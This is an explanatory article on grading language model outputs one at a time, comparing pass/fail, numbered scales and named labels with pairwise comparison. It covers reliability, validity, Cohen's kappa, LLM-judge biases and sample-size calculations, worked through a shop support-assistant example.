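# Grading language model outputs directly: scales, labels, rubrics, and human and model graders

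## What direct grading is

Direct grading means judging a language model's outputs one at a time against a written standard and giving each a number on a scale or a label such as pass or fail. The output may be a chat reply, a summary, a legal analysis or a block of code. The grader may be an expert in the subject, a person trained to apply the standard, or an LLM judge, which is a second language model with a grading prompt. Companies use the grades to decide whether a new version of a product is fit to release, and developers also use them as rewards in training.

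In direct grading, the grader judges one output without a competing output to compare it with. The practice has several names. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls it "single answer grading". *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of LLM judges on programming tasks, calls it "point-wise", and Eugene Yan's guide *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators* calls it "direct scoring".

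### The parts of a grading task

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant built on a language model. A customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived twelve days ago with a cracked lid, and asks for a refund. Under the shop's policy, anyone who reports a damaged item within 30 days gets a full refund, and the shop pays the return postage. The assistant replies: "I'm sorry about the kettle. You'll get your full $64 back once it reaches our warehouse. Please post it to us at your own cost." The reply is polite, clear and right about the refund, but wrong about the postage.

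The *output* is that reply. The *context* is everything else the grader has to read, here the customer's message, the order record and the policy. Without the policy, a grader could catch the postage error only by luck. Context can also include a reference answer, which is an example of a correct response and can make grading much more accurate. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten maths questions, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When they first had GPT-4 solve each problem on its own and then put that solution in the grading prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

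The *rubric* is the written standard. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric for the kettle reply would require one overall judgement, while an analytic one would require separate scores for accuracy, clarity and tone. An atomic rubric would consist of yes-or-no items, such as whether the reply correctly states who pays the postage.

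The task designer also fixes the *set of allowed grades*, which can include an option to give no judgment. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, let judges answer "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess". When the *grader* is a model, *CodeJudgeBench* writes grading as J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q), where p is the task, r is the response, q is the grading instruction (including any rubric), ⊕ joins the three into a single prompt, and J is the verdict.

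The last part is the *rule that turns grades into a result*. The shop might report the share of replies that pass, or the mean of the 1-to-5 scores. If several graders look at each reply, it might require all of them to pass it, or require a weighted total to reach a threshold; Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists both options. Rounding can also matter. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Perplexity's Decider, a model that picks a grade without writing any text, on essays by language learners. The human label for each criterion was the mean of the raters' scores, and nearly half of those means fell exactly between two levels. The Decider appeared to be 0.46 of a level too strict when halves were rounded up, but the gap nearly disappeared when the labels were rounded down.

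### One reply, three grades

The same kettle reply can get a grade in any of three forms:

| Form | Standard | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Fail any reply that contradicts the shop's policy | Fail |
| 1 to 5 | 5: correct, complete and clear. 3: right refund decision, with one error that would cost the customer money or time. 1: wrong refund decision | 3 |
| Named label | Choose one: no failure, wrong refund decision, misstated policy, unsupported claim, poor tone | Misstated policy |

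The descriptions attached to 5, 3 and 1 are called anchors, and they define what the grades on the scale mean. The shop learns something different about the same reply from each row. The "fail" shows that the reply should not have been sent. The 3 shows roughly how bad the reply was but doesn't identify the fault, since a wrong warehouse address would also have earned a 3. The label points an engineer to the fault but doesn't show how much harm it did. Practitioners disagree about which form to use, and some prefer pass/fail because graders who are unsure can choose a middle grade on a scale.

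### When another method fits better

In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two outputs and decides which is better, or calls a tie. The kettle reply is wrong about the postage, but it still beats a reply that refuses the refund outright. The comparison ranks the two replies without establishing whether either was good enough to send, which is a question for direct grading. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how models mark students' mathematics, links single-output scoring to uses that need an absolute judgement, such as educational feedback.

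Outcome-based evaluation judges only the final result of a task. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent tells the user the flight is booked, and the evaluator checks whether a reservation exists in the database. For the kettle, the evaluator would look for a $64 refund in the payment records. The refund could well be there even if the customer had paid for postage that the shop owed.

A condition needs no human or model grader if an exact rule settles it, because a few lines of code can apply the rule the same way every time at almost no cost. In *AI Evals*, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar describe a test for an assistant that manages contacts. The test supplies a new contact, then queries the database for exactly one matching record. They point out that such a check needs no human labels either. The shop could verify the refund amount and the order number in this way. The postage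 statement is harder to check with code, because a search for "we pay return postage" would fail a good reply that offers a free return label. Anthropic lists this brittleness towards valid variations as a weakness of code-based grading. A human or model grader is more useful where acceptable answers can take many forms.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent grading of the same output gives the same grade. Validity is how well the grade measures the quality it is meant to measure. If three graders see the kettle reply without the policy, all three pass it because they know that many shops charge for returns. They would pass it again next week, so their grades are reliable, but they are wrong. Inconsistent grades can't all be right. If a grader passes a reply on Monday and fails the identical reply on Tuesday, at least one of the grades is a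 mistake.

A consistent grader can still measure the wrong thing. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) had teams of three AI agents, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, plan a trip together after one agent was deliberately given a wrong destination. A GPT-4o-mini judge flagged every statement that conflicted with the true facts. When the agents could read each other's messages, the rate of flagged facts rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which looked like an error spreading through the team. Rodrigues then had three other judges separate wrong values that an agent asserted from those it only reported as a teammate's claim. Asserted errors differed by −0.02 between teams that could read each other's messages and teams that could not, which was indistinguishable from zero. When the same three judges counted every mention, most of the original rise came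 back. The first judge had followed its instruction well enough, but the instruction measured how often a wrong value appeared, while the study was meant to measure how often an agent accepted it as true. Human labels have not yet confirmed the re-scoring, and in later trials one way of counting gave a small increase in asserted errors.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges then scored how thorough each step of the reasoning was. On a coefficient where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges' agreement with each other was 0.41. Their scores correlated much more weakly with the students' averaged scores (0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7). Raina and colleagues conclude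 that the judges are reliable but not valid, which is probably too strong. The students' agreement with each other was only 0.09 on the same coefficient, because nearly all their scores were 4 or 5, and it is hard for anything to correlate with scores that vary so little. The study does establish that the judges share a scoring pattern that the students do not.

Language models often share patterns of this sort. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. A judge that shares a mistake with the model it grades will mark the mistake as correct. Rao and Callison-Burch (September 2026) found something similar among judges.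 They studied Jev, a judge model that returns only probabilities, and compared its most confident errors on graded scales with the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same items. Of those verdicts, 96% repeated Jev's error, compared with about 50% if the judges had erred independently. "Error" here means departure from the human label, and some labels may reflect conventions missing from the rubric. Even so, a second model's agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement from an independent judge would be.

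One direct way to test validity is to change the output and see whether the grade responds as it should. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with scientific claims and seven LLM judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. Some edits altered only the wording, while others altered what the claim covered or how strongly it committed to a conclusion. Human annotators confirmed that the second kind changed the correct verdict. With each judge set to be at least 90% stable under rewording, the judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The shop could run the same test in a minute. The grade should not change if the apology is reworded, but it should go from fail to pass if "at your own cost" is replaced with "at our cost".

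### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Reliability is the easier of the two to put a number on. Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 support replies as pass or fail:

| | Grader B: pass | Grader B: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: pass** | 45 | 5 |
| **Grader A: fail** | 5 | 45 |

They agree on 45 + 45 = 90 replies, so percent agreement is 0.90. Some of that would happen by accident. Two people tossing coins would agree on about half the replies without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes this accidental share:

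kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of replies on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by accident, given how often each of them uses each grade. Both graders passed 50 replies out of 100. If their grades were independent, both would pass a given reply with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and both would fail it with probability 0.25, so p_e = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. We would expect 50 agreements by chance, and the graders reached 40 of the other 50 possible agreements.

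Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. By a common convention that Yan repeats, 0.21 to 0.40 counts as fair and 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of expert-annotated errors, reports a kappa of 0.932 for two annotators who agreed on 96.6% of 648 programming questions. These figures imply that p_e was about 0.50, so the annotators must have split the questions fairly evenly. When almost everything passes, kappa can be low even though the graders rarely disagree.

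Neither agreement nor kappa measures validity. If both graders missed the postage error, the kettle reply is among the 45 that both passed, and it raises both figures. A test–retest check, in which one grader grades the same replies twice, doesn't measure validity either. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, note that a judge that always preferred the first of two answers would get a perfect test–retest score.

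### From rating scales to LLM judges

Direct grading is much older than language models. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described a fault in human ratings called the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. The 1-to-5 format is named after another psychologist, Rensis Likert. Researchers who built text-generating systems adopted such scales and had people rate machine-written summaries and dialogue for qualities such as fluency or relevance. Human rating was slow and expensive. Automatic alternatives such as BLEU and ROUGE scored a text by its overlap with a reference, which is little use when a question has many good answers.

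In 2023 several groups used language models instead of people as raters. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (March 2023) gave ChatGPT instructions for one task and one quality at a time, and found high correlation with human scores in most cases. G-Eval did much the same with GPT-4. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues released in June, has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. GPT-4 could grade each answer on a 10-point scale. In addition, 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better.

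LLM judges became popular because, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human votes 85% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, GPT-4's single grades matched the human votes on 60% of items, and humans matched each other on 63%. If chance agreement (p_e) is 50% without ties and 33% with them, GPT-4's kappa is roughly 0.70 without ties and 0.40 with them.

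These numbers are historical, and nobody would now choose this model as a judge. They are also weaker evidence about direct grading than people often assume, because only the order of the scores counted. To compare GPT-4's single grades with the votes, Zheng and colleagues converted the grades into preferences by counting the higher-scoring answer as the winner. A judge that marked every answer two points too high, but kept them in the same order, would have reached the same 85%.

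## Grading one output or comparing two

Suppose the online shop is deciding whether to replace its support assistant with a new version. It runs the same 200 customer messages through both, and a grader picks the better reply to each. The new version wins 140 times, or 70%. Both versions also give dangerous advice in a tenth of their replies, such as telling a customer that a kettle with a frayed cord is safe to use. The shop can't learn this from the win rate, because the new version could have won just as often if neither had ever given dangerous advice.

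If the grader judged each reply alone, the shop would find that both versions fail 10% of the time, and it could check that figure against a limit it had set in advance. But the identical failure rates wouldn't show that one version writes better replies than the other.

### An order without a standard

Analysts often turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system a strength, θ, and sets the probability that system A beats system B to

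P(A beats B) = e^(θ_A) / (e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

The win rate depends only on the difference between the two strengths. A 70% win rate corresponds to a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so strengths of 0.85 and 0 fit the results exactly as well as strengths of 5.85 and 5. The analyst therefore has to pick a zero point by convention, and more comparisons between the two assistants can't show where "good enough to send" lies on the scale.

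This also makes progress hard to track. A 70% win rate in March and a 60% win rate in June may be against different opponents, and the rate of dangerous advice could stay the same through a string of such wins. The shop can, however, compare a 10% failure rate in March with a 4% failure rate in June, as long as the rubric, the grader and the mix of messages stay the same.

Direct grades have a stated meaning, but they are coarse, and graders use them differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured the effect with 15 art experts and 150 Chinese paintings. The paintings fell into three categories, each graded by five of the experts. The experts scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and also compared pairs of paintings on the same qualities.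 They agreed more about the order of the paintings when comparing than when rating. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all graders produce the same ranking and 0 when they show no agreement, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Each expert made far more comparisons than ratings, which would reduce the effect of occasional mistakes, but comparisons still produced more agreement when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements. The difference tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

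The comparisons still had no fixed units, so Zhao and colleagues used the ratings to supply them. They took paintings on whose ratings the experts closely agreed, treated these as anchors, and converted each painting's strength q into a score:

score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^(−(aq + b)))

The formula keeps every score between 1 and 5, and a and b are chosen to fit the anchors' average ratings. With the anchors, scores from two ways of calculating strengths differed by 0.157 of a point on average, compared with 0.282 without them. Although paintings are very different from support replies, a team that needs both a fine-grained ranking and a meaningful scale could use the same method on text.

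### When irrelevant features change the verdict

A format that picks up small differences can also pick up differences that shouldn't count. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this on pairs of answers from MT-Bench. Four openly available models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, and the 3B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5) judged the answers both by comparing them and by scoring each one from 1 to 7. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the answer the judge ranked lower, making it more assertive, more wordy and academic, or more flattering. It was told to leave every fact, number and mistake unchanged.

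When the judges saw the pairs again, their preference flipped to the rewritten answer in about 35% of comparisons, compared with about 9% of cases with direct scores. The gap appeared for every judge and every style of rewriting. The rewritten answer was the one the judge itself had ranked lower, and many MT-Bench questions have no single right answer, so these percentages measure changed verdicts rather than errors.

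Tripathi and colleagues ran a second experiment with an objective standard. They adapted 400 prompts so that each contained a question and three formatting rules that code could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. They told the judges to assess only the formatting. When two answers obeyed all the rules and differed only in style, the judges' direct scores correctly tied in 85% to 93% of cases. When comparing the two answers, the same judges called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt offered that option.

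They then paired an answer that obeyed the rules with an assertive one that broke some of them. The two larger judges became much less accurate at comparing answers, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two rules, but their direct scores stayed about as accurate as before.

This probably happens because a comparison draws the judge's attention to whatever differs between the two answers. If both follow the formatting rules, the most visible remaining difference may be tone. A judge that sees only one answer has just the rubric to check it against. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a similar pattern on 29 tasks. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini regularly picked winners between answers whose average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. However, those answers averaged above 9, so the scores had little room to show any real difference.

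The coarseness of the scale may also explain part of the stability in the MT-Bench experiment. If an assertive tone shifts a judge's assessment by a third of a point, the score on a seven-point scale can stay the same, and it would also stay the same after a real improvement of that size. Coarseness can't be the whole explanation, because the direct scores still separated answers that obeyed the formatting rules from answers that broke them.

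The effect can distort rankings of models. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench more assertive. Those models rose sharply in a ranking based on Llama 3.3 70B's comparisons, while a ranking based on its direct scores changed less.

All four judges date from 2024 and are far behind current models, so the 35% and 9% describe only models of that period. The experiments left out GPT judges, partly because those judges strongly prefer answers in a particular position. The experiments also didn't test whether judges do better when they write out their reasoning before the verdict, and they included no human graders.

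### Lawyers using both formats

An experiment with lawyers seems to support the opposite conclusion. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers at Stanford University and the companies Snorkel AI and Harvey recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The lawyers judged outputs for 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or preparing questions for a client interview. On each task, a lawyer saw three outputs and either scored them all with a rubric or compared them in pairs, with no option to declare a tie. Lawyers switched format from one task to the next. Legal experts wrote a separate rubric for each task, with points for specific content and deductions for faults such as invented material.

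The researchers needed an order of quality to test the formats against, and they created one with prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every output. Its instructions set six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". The question was how often each format would put the output from the higher level ahead:

| Grader | Comparison | Rubric |
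|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |

Tied rubric scores count as half a success, so 50% is chance. All eight LLM judges tested recovered the intended order more often by comparing two outputs than by scoring each with a rubric. The lawyers were also faster at comparing, with a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison and 4.7 minutes per rubric score.

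*JudgmentBench* also reports a much larger gap between comparisons and rubrics after pooling the lawyers' judgements on each task. The rank correlation with the intended order then averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Pooling turns a weak but consistent signal into a strong one. Each pair of levels within a task received about 17 comparisons. If 17 people vote independently and each is right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. The 0.908 is therefore a fair guide for a benchmark with many graders per task, but the 66.9% is more relevant to a team with one lawyer per output.

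Both figures depend on whether the "excellent" outputs were really better. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience judged that prompting produced realistic variation, and GPT-5.4 preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 trial pairs. But the higher-level output was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs the lawyers compared, so a grader who always chose the longer document would have scored higher than everyone in the table.

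The researchers investigated this by asking 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons. They kept each excellent output but generated a new version of the weaker one, which was now longer by roughly as much as it had been shorter. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. To separate length from everything else, they assumed that length had helped the excellent output in the first round exactly as much as it hurt it in the second:

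70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Here L is the part of the advantage associated with length, and Q is the rest. Solving the equations gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. With length balanced, the lawyers would choose the excellent output about 57% of the time, which is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain, because the two figures come from different sets of pairs and rubric scores may also depend on length. L may not all be bias, since a longer legal analysis may cover more of what the client needs, and the new outputs may have differed in ways other than length.

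The weak rubric results may also have more to do with these particular rubrics than with direct grading in general. The lawyers gave outputs from different levels the same points in about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons. GPT-5.4's average award for good content rose with the intended level, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3 points, but its average deduction also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the totals were almost flat at 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. If those deductions were fair, the "excellent" outputs contained more faults as well as more good content, and the rubric scores reflected a problem that the intended order left out. Deductions don't explain the lawyers' results, which changed little when the deductions were removed.

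The findings of *JudgmentBench* and of Tripathi and colleagues are compatible. In both, comparisons were more sensitive than direct grades to differences between outputs. This sensitivity was a fault in the study by Tripathi and colleagues, which introduced differences that should not count, but a success in *JudgmentBench*, which defined its differences as quality even though one of them was length.

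Comparing saved the lawyers time, but it produced only one preference, while a rubric produced a judgement on each of 2 to 26 criteria, which a developer could use to find out what went wrong. The lawyers who compared may also have been quick because they relied on cues such as length. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant time advantage for comparison when people judged image captions at about ten seconds each. The paper suggests that comparison saves more time when a task takes more thought.

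### What practitioners prefer

Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *EvalAssist*, studied 15 IBM employees with experience of evaluating models. Each participant wrote criteria for an LLM judge, looked at its verdicts on a few outputs, and revised the criteria until satisfied. They did this with both direct grading and pairwise comparison for three tasks: choosing good article summaries, judging whether an office-party email was inclusive, and checking whether answers were faithful to a company document. Afterwards, seven preferred direct grading, four preferred pairwise comparison, and four said it depended on the task.

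Participants who chose direct grading liked having more control and a separate verdict on each output. One pointed out that a ranking puts outputs in order even when all of them are bad. Those who chose comparison found defining the levels of a rubric harder than writing one sentence about what made an output better, particularly for something as broad as a good summary. One undecided participant would check compliance with a rubric and find the best result by comparison.

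The easier wording can hide a disagreement. Some participants thought an inclusive email should mention every holiday, while others thought it should mention none. A team that asks a judge which of two emails is more inclusive may never notice this disagreement, but it is harder to miss when the team has to write down what counts as a pass.

The study is better evidence about which format people prefer than about which works better. The paper's conclusion states that human and model verdicts agreed more under direct grading, but its results section reports only a marginal difference between tasks and no effect of format. Participants found the judge's explanations more helpful in direct grading, possibly because the tool showed those explanations beside each result and put the explanations for comparisons behind an extra click.

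### Choosing a format, or using both

Direct grading is better when each output has to meet a requirement. Yan's guide, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators*, gives faithfulness to a source as an example. A summary with one invented fact is more faithful than one with five, but a newspaper can't print either. Direct grading also suits live services, where each customer gets one reply and there is nothing to compare it with, and single steps in a long task, which often have no matching step in another attempt. A preference between two outputs doesn't show a team what went wrong or whether the failure rate has fallen since last month.

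Comparison is more useful when a team has to choose between a few acceptable candidates, and when direct scores are too close to separate them. It also suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they define, such as tone or persuasiveness. It may also save expert time, if the lawyers' results carry over to the task. Whoever runs the comparison should show each pair in both orders and check whether the winners are simply longer or more assertive.

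The number of comparisons depends on what the team compares. Comparing two assistants takes one comparison per customer message. Fully ranking n outputs to the same message takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten outputs and 1,225 for fifty, while direct grading takes n grades. Teams can skip some pairs and infer the missing results, but that works only if the preferences are consistent. In an older test by Tripathi and colleagues, Llama 3 70B preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 7.6% of samples.

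Many teams need to enforce requirements and also choose the best candidate. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that they could filter outputs by direct grading and then rank the remaining ones by comparison. Suppose the shop tests a candidate assistant against its current one on 200 messages. It first grades all 400 replies as pass or fail on its requirements, which are to state the policy correctly and give no dangerous advice:

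| | Current passes | Current fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate passes** | 160 | 12 |
| **Candidate fails** | 20 | 8 |

The candidate fails on 28 messages (14%) and the current assistant on 20 (10%). The shop then compares replies only on the 160 messages where both passed, so a dangerous reply can't win by sounding confident. The candidate wins 112 of these comparisons (70%).

If the shop had only run comparisons, it would probably have released the candidate. Even a grader who always preferred a passing reply to a failing one, and split the eight double failures evenly, would have given the candidate 112 + 12 + 4 = 128 wins out of 200, or 64%. With both sets of results, the shop can see that customers may well prefer the candidate's replies, but that it has to lower the candidate's failure rate before release. It should report the 70% with the number of messages it is based on, 160, because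 both assistants handled those messages correctly and they are probably easier than the rest.

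## Choosing pass/fail, a numbered scale or named labels

The shop graded its 400 replies as pass or fail. It could instead have scored them from 1 to 5, or labeled each faulty reply with its fault. The choice affects how many replies the shop has to grade and what it can learn from the grades.

### The case for pass/fail

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar recommend pass/fail for most products. In *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), they argue that annotators draw the line between a 3 and a 4 in different places and often pick a middle grade to avoid a hard decision. With only two grades, a team has to decide what counts as acceptable, and graders don't lose time debating adjacent scores.

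Eugene Yan describes the same difficulty in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* (2025), for both human and LLM judges, even with detailed rubrics. Managers sometimes ask for a finer scale so that they can move the passing threshold later, but in his experience they never do. They ask him to recommend a threshold and then report a pass rate, which the team could have collected from the start.

Models have trouble telling adjacent grades apart. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) uses a 0-to-2 scale because of a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, GPT-4's ten grades separated only three levels of quality (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10). In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a newer judge, Gemini 3 Flash, on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. On four criteria with ordered grades, such as helpfulness, it matched the reference label exactly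 in 38% to 58% of cases and was within one grade in 85% to 93%. On factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion, it matched in 87%. The comparison is imperfect because the criteria differ in difficulty and more grades give a judge more ways to miss.

Some models also avoid the ends of a scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score 597 drawings of a clock face, a common test for cognitive impairment, from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). The models tended to give the worst drawings a 1 and the best a 4. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each grade, didn't remove the effect. On the chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash's grades instead clustered towards the ends, so a team can't assume its own judge will follow either pattern.

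One-point errors become serious once someone applies a threshold. In the clock test, a score of 3 or below suggests impairment. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the reference score on 82% of the drawings, but it scored 72% of the unimpaired ones at 3 or below. A team that scores from 1 to 5 and picks a threshold afterwards still depends on the judge getting that boundary right. A pass/fail rubric at least defines the boundary for the judge.

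Even with only two grades, judges can draw the line between them in different places. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer in the prompt. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy. Wrong answers that they accepted made up 81.3% of their mistakes with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. The judges were about equally accurate under both prompts, but they were more lenient under the minimal one.

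### Do scales need larger samples?

Husain and Shankar also claim that detecting a difference takes a larger sample with a 1-to-5 scale than with pass/fail. The opposite is true for an ideal grader, because pass/fail discards information by giving the same grade to an excellent reply and one that barely passes.

Suppose the quality of the shop's replies is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the shop wants to detect a small change in the average. The average of n exact ratings has a sampling variance of σ²/n.

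Now suppose the grader passes every reply above the median. The pass rate starts at 50%, and its sampling variance is 0.25/n. A small rise of δ in average quality raises the pass rate by δ/(σ√(2π)). Dividing the variance by the square of that slope converts it back into units of quality:

(0.25/n) × 2πσ² = (π/2) × σ²/n

The variance with pass/fail labels is about 1.57 times the variance with exact ratings. Pass/fail therefore keeps 2/π of the information, or about 64%, and it takes about 157 pass/fail labels to match the precision of 100 exact ratings.

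A 1-to-5 scale isn't exact either, but it loses much less. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, a statistical note for medical researchers, puts it this way: with four or five groups the loss "can be quite small". Under the same assumptions as before, the sample sizes are:

| Grades | Number needed to match 100 exact ratings |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5, all five grades equally common | 113 |
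| Pass/fail, half of replies pass | 157 |
| Pass/fail, half pass, 10% of labels wrong at random | 245 |
| Pass/fail, 90% of replies pass | 292 |

The last row is the most relevant to a mature product. When most replies pass comfortably, few are near the pass/fail threshold, so a small change in quality changes few grades.

The scale loses its advantage if its grades are noisy enough. Suppose each rating contains a random error with variance τ², while the pass/fail labels contain no errors. The variance of the average rating is then (σ² + τ²)/n, and the two formats break even when

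τ² = (π/2 − 1)σ² ≈ 0.57σ²

The shop can check this by having two people rate the same replies. If their errors are independent and of this size, their ratings will correlate at σ²/(σ² + τ²), which is again 2/π, or about 0.64. If the correlation is lower, error-free pass/fail labels would need fewer replies than the ratings would.

But real pass/fail labels contain errors too. If a grader misjudges a reply before choosing a grade, both formats lose the same proportion of information, so pass/fail still keeps only 64% as much as the rating. Husain and Shankar's claim therefore holds only if the scale itself adds enough noise to offset this advantage, for example because graders disagree about what a 4 means.

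Adding a third grade to a pass/fail scale may reduce agreement only slightly. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software design, LLM judges graded each of 39,698 response-criterion pairs nine times. Any two judgements of the same pair agreed 94.1% of the time on whether the response satisfied the criterion, and 92.3% of the time when the judges also had to distinguish "contradicted" from "unsatisfied". Those three grades have clear meanings, however, and judges would probably disagree more over five degrees of helpfulness.

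A 1 to 5 scale can also need more replies than pass/fail if the analyst ignores the order of the grades. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a chi-squared test that treats the grades as five unrelated categories would need about 8% more replies than pass/fail grading where half the replies pass. The test checks for any change in the pattern of grades, which is harder to detect than a shift up or down.

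All this applies to measuring average quality. If the shop wants to know its failure rate, pass/fail labels measure it directly, and converting 1-to-5 grades into passes and failures doesn't reduce the number of outputs it needs to grade. The shop may still need a large sample. In Yan's example, a product must have a failure rate below 5%. If 3% of 200 outputs fail, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 5.4%, so the team can't rule out a rate above the limit. If 3% of 400 outputs fail, the upper end falls to 4.7%.

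### Which numbers to use

A team that wants a numbered scale also has to choose its range. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six models to score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral 7B. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chatbot answers.

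Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + error variance)

It is 1 when all raters give identical scores. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one rater is consistently more generous than another. The comparison was between the average human score and the average model score for each item:

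| Scale | ICC | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale came first, with an ICC 0.013 higher than the 0–100 scale's. That lead could well be chance, because an ICC near 0.85 from 150 items has a standard error of about 0.02. The order also varied by task. Agreement was highest on 0–10 for chatbot answers from MT-Bench (0.570, against 0.517 on 0–5) and on 0–100 for sentence similarity (0.928, against 0.905). The choice of model mattered more than the range. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the human average went from 0.596 for Mistral 7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o.

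These results don't settle how many grades a scale should have. Raters could give fractional scores, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, and nobody graded the items as pass or fail.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's newer judges, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, did slightly better with finer scales. They rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity. Converted to a 1-to-7 scale, their average error was 0.44 points when they used 0–1 or 0–100, and 0.55 when they used 1–7 or −3 to 3. Rounding explains at least part of the difference, because the human standard was an average of several ratings, and a judge restricted to whole numbers can't answer 4.6. The only large distortion came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they took 0 to mean "neutral" instead of the middle of the range. Among the other scales,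 changing the range shifted the average toxicity score by only 0.07 points.

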